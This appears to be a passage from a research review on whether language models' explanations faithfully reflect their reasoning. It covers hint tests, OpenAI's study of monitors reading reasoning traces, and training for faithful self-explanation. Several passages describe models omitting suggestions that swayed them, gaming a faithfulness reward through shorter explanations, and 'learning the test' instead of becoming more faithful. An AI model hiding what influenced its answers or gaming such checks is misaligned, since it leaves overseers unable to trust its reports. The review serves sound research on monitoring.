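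Radhakrishnan and colleagues used 300 questions from each of four sets. One was OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, and the others tested general knowledge and common misconceptions. The results were:

| Measure | Direct answer, with solved examples | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one conversation | Sub-questions, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all four sets | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
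| Accuracy, OpenBookQA | 88.0% | 91.0% | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| Score when reasoning is cut short (0–100) | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Answering sub-questions in separate conversations gave the best result on all three tests of faithfulness. On the science questions, however, its accuracy was 5.3 points lower than with a chain of thought, a difference of 16 questions out of 300. It also scored slightly below direct answers, although that difference of seven questions could be chance. One likely cause of the lower accuracy is that the model sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, such as "What is the final pressure?" with no mention of the cylinder.

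The tests that altered the reasoning also had the least effect on OpenBookQA, the only set of science questions, so the benefit was smallest there. The researchers estimated that more than two-thirds of the inserted mistakes should almost certainly have changed the answer, but at most about a third did.

In the test with a suggested answer, the model never mentioned the suggestion under any of the methods, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues counted a smaller loss of accuracy as greater faithfulness. This is a narrower measure than honesty about the suggestion. Separate conversations usefully reduced the suggestion's effect, but the explanations still did not mention it. In a related test, the method seemed to make the model less inclined to agree with users' stated opinions. The researchers attribute this to sub-questions that left out what the user believed, and they do not count it as a gain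 in faithfulness.

Using sub-questions in a single conversation also gives mixed results across the tests. Compared with a chain of thought, this method made the model three times as likely to change its answer after a mistake, but also more vulnerable to a wrong suggestion. Radhakrishnan and colleagues average the test results and rank the method above a chain of thought, but the chain of thought is the better choice for someone worried about wrong suggestions.

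### Later prompting studies

There is little later evidence on prompting. In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tried several prompts on 20 medical licensing questions. They altered facts in each question, such as a symptom, and calculated the correlation between how much each fact changed the answer and how important the explanation made it seem, with 1 being a perfect score. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.17 with a step-by-step prompt and 0.06 when it explained its answer afterwards. A third prompt hid the key details behind placeholders and had the model choose which ones to reveal before answering. This limits what can influence the answer, as using separate conversations does. The model scored 0.18 with this prompt.

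McMillan and colleagues conclude that prompting strongly affects faithfulness, but their data can't establish this for medical questions, because the other two scores fall within the 90% confidence interval around the first (−0.11 to 0.47). They also describe accuracy as fairly stable across prompts, but GPT-4.1-mini fell from 92% with step-by-step reasoning to 79% when it answered first, though this is a difference of fewer than three answers on 20 questions.

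A sensible-sounding prompt can also reduce faithfulness. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked for the key evidence first, they got less faithful edits. They suggest that the stated evidence may reflect the structure of the prompt more than the model's decision.

### When asking for an explanation changes the answer

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that asking for an explanation can change a model's decision. In that study, ChatGPT judged whether 100 sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. It got 92 right when it gave only a verdict and a confidence level. When it also had to score the importance of every word, it got 88 right if the scores came after the verdict and 85 if they came before. When it had to list only the most important words, it got 83 and 80 right, respectively.

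The drop from 92 to 88 could be chance, but the drop from 92 to 80 probably isn't. Equally good prompts would show a gap this large less than 4% of the time, even if they never failed on the same sentence.

When the model gave its scores after the verdict, any effect on the verdict must have come from the instruction to give scores. Sin and colleagues found the opposite effect on GPQA, where asking for a justification after the answer made most models more accurate. The kind of explanation may account for the difference. Word-by-word scores may be a poor way to represent how a reader judges a review, as Huang and colleagues suspect, whereas a justification of a physics answer includes the relevant physics.

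Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite James Chua and Owain Evans as reporting that accuracy fell when "Please answer this question" was added to the prompt. In the Wharton tests on GPQA Diamond, "please" had no consistent effect on the total score, though it did change individual answers.

Huang and colleagues treat the same model with two different prompts as two different models. When they removed words from a sentence to test an explanation, they kept the request for an explanation in the prompt, even though they didn't need the new explanations. Otherwise, they would have compared an explanation from one process with answers from another.

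A student can avoid the problem by asking for the answer first and the explanation in the next message. The answer is then the same one the student would have received without asking for an explanation, but the explanation is post-hoc. With a step-by-step prompt, the reasoning may have helped to produce the answer, but a direct question might have produced a different answer.

### Longer reasoning

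OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of how much a second model, the monitor, can learn about a reasoning model from its trace. In some, the monitor must detect whether a hint changed the answer. In others, experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took. The tests cover mathematics, physics and health questions, and cheating on code. The overall score multiplies the share of cases with the behavior that the monitor detects by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that detects 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

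Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and monitors that read the reasoning trace did far better than those that saw only the model's actions and answers. OpenAI also trained a series of models of different sizes and compared them at equal ability, measured partly on GPQA Diamond. A small model reasoning for longer could roughly match a large one reasoning briefly, and the monitor could learn more from the small model's trace. Using the small model this way requires extra computation and slightly reduces ability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and one model's results differed noticeably from the others'.

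A longer trace has more places where a hint could appear, so it can be more informative even if each statement in it is no more accurate. The result is also compatible with Hassid and colleagues' finding that the longest of several chains is often wrong, because they compared chains for the same question at one setting, while OpenAI compared different amounts of reasoning effort.

OpenAI also tried asking a follow-up question, such as whether the model had used the hint meaningfully. This helped most when the original reasoning was short. The model's reasoning before its reply gave the monitor more information than the reply did, which is a disadvantage for users who see only replies. Reasoning traces were also much less informative on a test of whether models adjust their judgements to please the user.

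These results are a year old. The AI Security Institute found newer models solving harder problems without visible reasoning, so on those problems even a long trace may omit reasoning that led to the answer.

### Training on the words that mattered

Training could improve explanations without a special prompt, but a developer needs examples of faithful explanations, and nobody has a certain way to recognise one. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built approximate examples by measurement. For each word *w* in a text, they calculated

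influence(w) = p(answer | text) − p(answer | text with w blanked out)

Suppose a model gives "I hate waking up early" a 95% probability of being negative, but only 40% when "hate" is blanked out. The influence of "hate" is the difference, 0.55. If no other word scores higher, the model learns to give "hate" as its explanation.

Doi and colleagues trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, a model based on Llama 2. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of short messages, sort news by topic and decide whether one sentence follows from another. To explain an answer, the model had to name the most important word, blank it out, or replace it to reverse the answer. An explanation passed if removing or changing that word changed the model's answer.

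Scores rose after training in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. On sentiment, the words the smaller model named passed 30% of the time, up from 12%, and the larger model's replacements passed 60% of the time, up from 30%. Training on the correct answers to the tasks brought no comparable improvement. On news topics, however, the smaller model's success at naming the important word fell from 25% to 20%.

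The scores are low partly because many answers do not depend on any single word. On sentiment, even the constructed explanations passed only 34% of the time for the smaller model.

Madsen and colleagues suggested in 2024 that researchers train a model on one style of explanation and test it on others, because improvement across styles would be evidence of a more general ability. Doi and colleagues found such transfer. A model trained to name important words also became better at blanking them out and replacing them. There were also signs of improvement on tasks outside the training data.

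But all three styles depend on finding the same word, so transfer between them is weaker evidence than it sounds. The models may also have learned which words usually affect any classifier's output, rather than which ones affected their own. Karvonen and colleagues' experiment makes this more likely, because training on a model's own behaviour had no advantage over training on another model's.

### Rewarding the right disclosures

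In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) turned a version of the hint test into a reward. They inserted either a single word or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. The model then explained its answer, and software checked whether the explanation mentioned the insertion. The model earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or omitted one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise.

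In one illustration, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to help. If inserting "secretly" before "stayed late" changes the model's answer to say that Jordan wanted the credit, the explanation should mention "secretly".

During training, the model wrote 16 explanations for each prompt, and the algorithm made those with higher rewards more likely. Half of the insertions in the data had changed the answer, so a model that mentioned every insertion would be right only half the time.

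The final measure is the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose 50 of 100 hints changed the answer, and the explanations mention 40 of those and 10 of the others. The correlation is

(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 0.6

With inserted words, reinforcement learning raised the correlation to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. If both kinds of error are equally common, the Llama score means that the model's disclosure or omission was correct about 77% of the time. Cheah and colleagues report higher scores for the teacher hints, 0.664 and 0.607, but they give the same figures for a different training method. Two methods are very unlikely to agree to three decimal places on both models, so at least one pair is probably a mistake.

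The other method, supervised fine-tuning, trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They became much better at this, with correlations of about 0.54 and 0.55 for inserted words. But when the same models had to explain an answer in their own words, they still often wrote that the inserted word had no effect.

The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to new sets of questions but barely to new kinds of insertion. Llama trained on inserted words reached a correlation of 0.18 on teacher hints. Training it on teacher hints did not help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

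Cheah and colleagues looked for signs that the models were gaming the reward. They found no increase in copying from the prompt, but the explanations got shorter, especially those that omitted the insertion. A short explanation is less likely to mention an irrelevant word by accident, so brevity is rewarded even if it removes useful detail. The labels marking which insertions mattered also came from the model before training, and may have become wrong as the model changed. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model's decisions shifting towards the old labels. The researchers did not measure accuracy on the tasks after training, so it is unknown whether training reduced it.

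### Agreement between words and behaviour

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose to make this kind of training general. Developers normally train a model on one answer at a time, but whether an explanation is faithful depends on how several answers fit together. Pres and colleagues would add a term to the training objective that scores related answers jointly:

ordinary objective + λ × agreement score

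The weight λ sets how much agreement counts. They call the property self-consistency, which here has nothing to do with majority voting.

For a chain of thought, the score would come from a counterfactual question about a factor described as decisive in the reasoning. If the reasoning includes the rule that the cylinder's pressure depends on absolute temperature, the developer can raise the final temperature to 600 kelvin. The score is 0 if the model now answers 4 atmospheres and −1 if it doesn't. The answer only has to follow from the stated rule, so a model that consistently applied a wrong rule and included it in its reasoning would also get the top score of 0. Its explanation would be faithful but invalid, so the ordinary objective still has to reward correct answers.

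Training can also change a model's behaviour to fit its description. A model that describes itself as converting temperatures to kelvin, but sometimes fails to, could be trained to do it every time. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model might make the two agree trivially, for instance by giving answers too cautious to contradict anything, and that how much ability it might lose is an open question. They also cite work in which training for consistency made models more likely to agree with users.

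### Learning the test

The main objection to this training is that a model may learn to score well on one measure of faithfulness without its explanations becoming more faithful in general. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They scored several chains of thought for each question with one measure, then trained the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst, and checked whether other measures improved too. They used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on OpenBookQA and a set of logic questions.

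Four of the measures came from Lanham and colleagues, who cut the chain short, inserted a mistake, reworded it or replaced it with dots. Training towards one of these measures improved another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on the logic set, compared with about 36 expected by chance. On OpenBookQA, training towards the mistake measure transferred worst, improving another measure in only 7 of 18 cases. It also made the rewording score worse in 8 of 12 cases across both sets. Sun and colleagues point out that a model scores better on the mistake test by changing its answer when the text changes, but better on the rewording test by keeping the same answer.

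Training worked better when it targeted unlearning, favouring reasoning chains whose steps changed the answer when the model was made to forget them. This improved the other measures in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on logic. These results are evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that a model learns only to pass the test it is trained on. But the gains were small. On OpenBookQA, the share of steps that changed the answer when unlearned rose by only about 5 percentage points.

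Accuracy rose in every configuration on OpenBookQA, by an average of 7.8% with imitation and 6.3% with preferences, and hardly changed on the logic questions. The drop in accuracy that Radhakrishnan and colleagues found in 2023 therefore seems to come from their prompting method rather than from faithfulness itself. Some of the gain may come from practice on similar science questions.

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B had to choose a good strategy to improve health and was given the fact that rest is beneficial. Before training, it chose a spa trip but wrote that the trip's benefits might not amount to better health. After training, it chose the same option and cited the fact about rest. The new explanation is more valid because its steps support the answer. It may also be more faithful, but the example can't show that, since the model might have chosen the spa trip for the same reason both times.

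A model can also score better on most of these tests by becoming worse at answering without its written reasoning. If it can no longer do a simple gas calculation internally, cutting the chain short will change its answer more often, and the chain will score as more faithful. The model would then depend more on its text, as Lanham and colleagues' weaker models did, without describing its own process any better. Comparing its accuracy on direct answers before and after training would show whether this had happened.

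A developer who trains towards one measure therefore needs a different kind of test to check the result, such as a hint test or a probe. Sun and colleagues left out hint tests because the results depend heavily on what researchers count as acknowledging the hint. They also warn that unlearning works poorly on calculations, since a model that forgets a number or an operator in one step may lose it everywhere. So their most promising training target is hardest to use on physics and chemistry calculations, where step-by-step prompts have raised scores the most.
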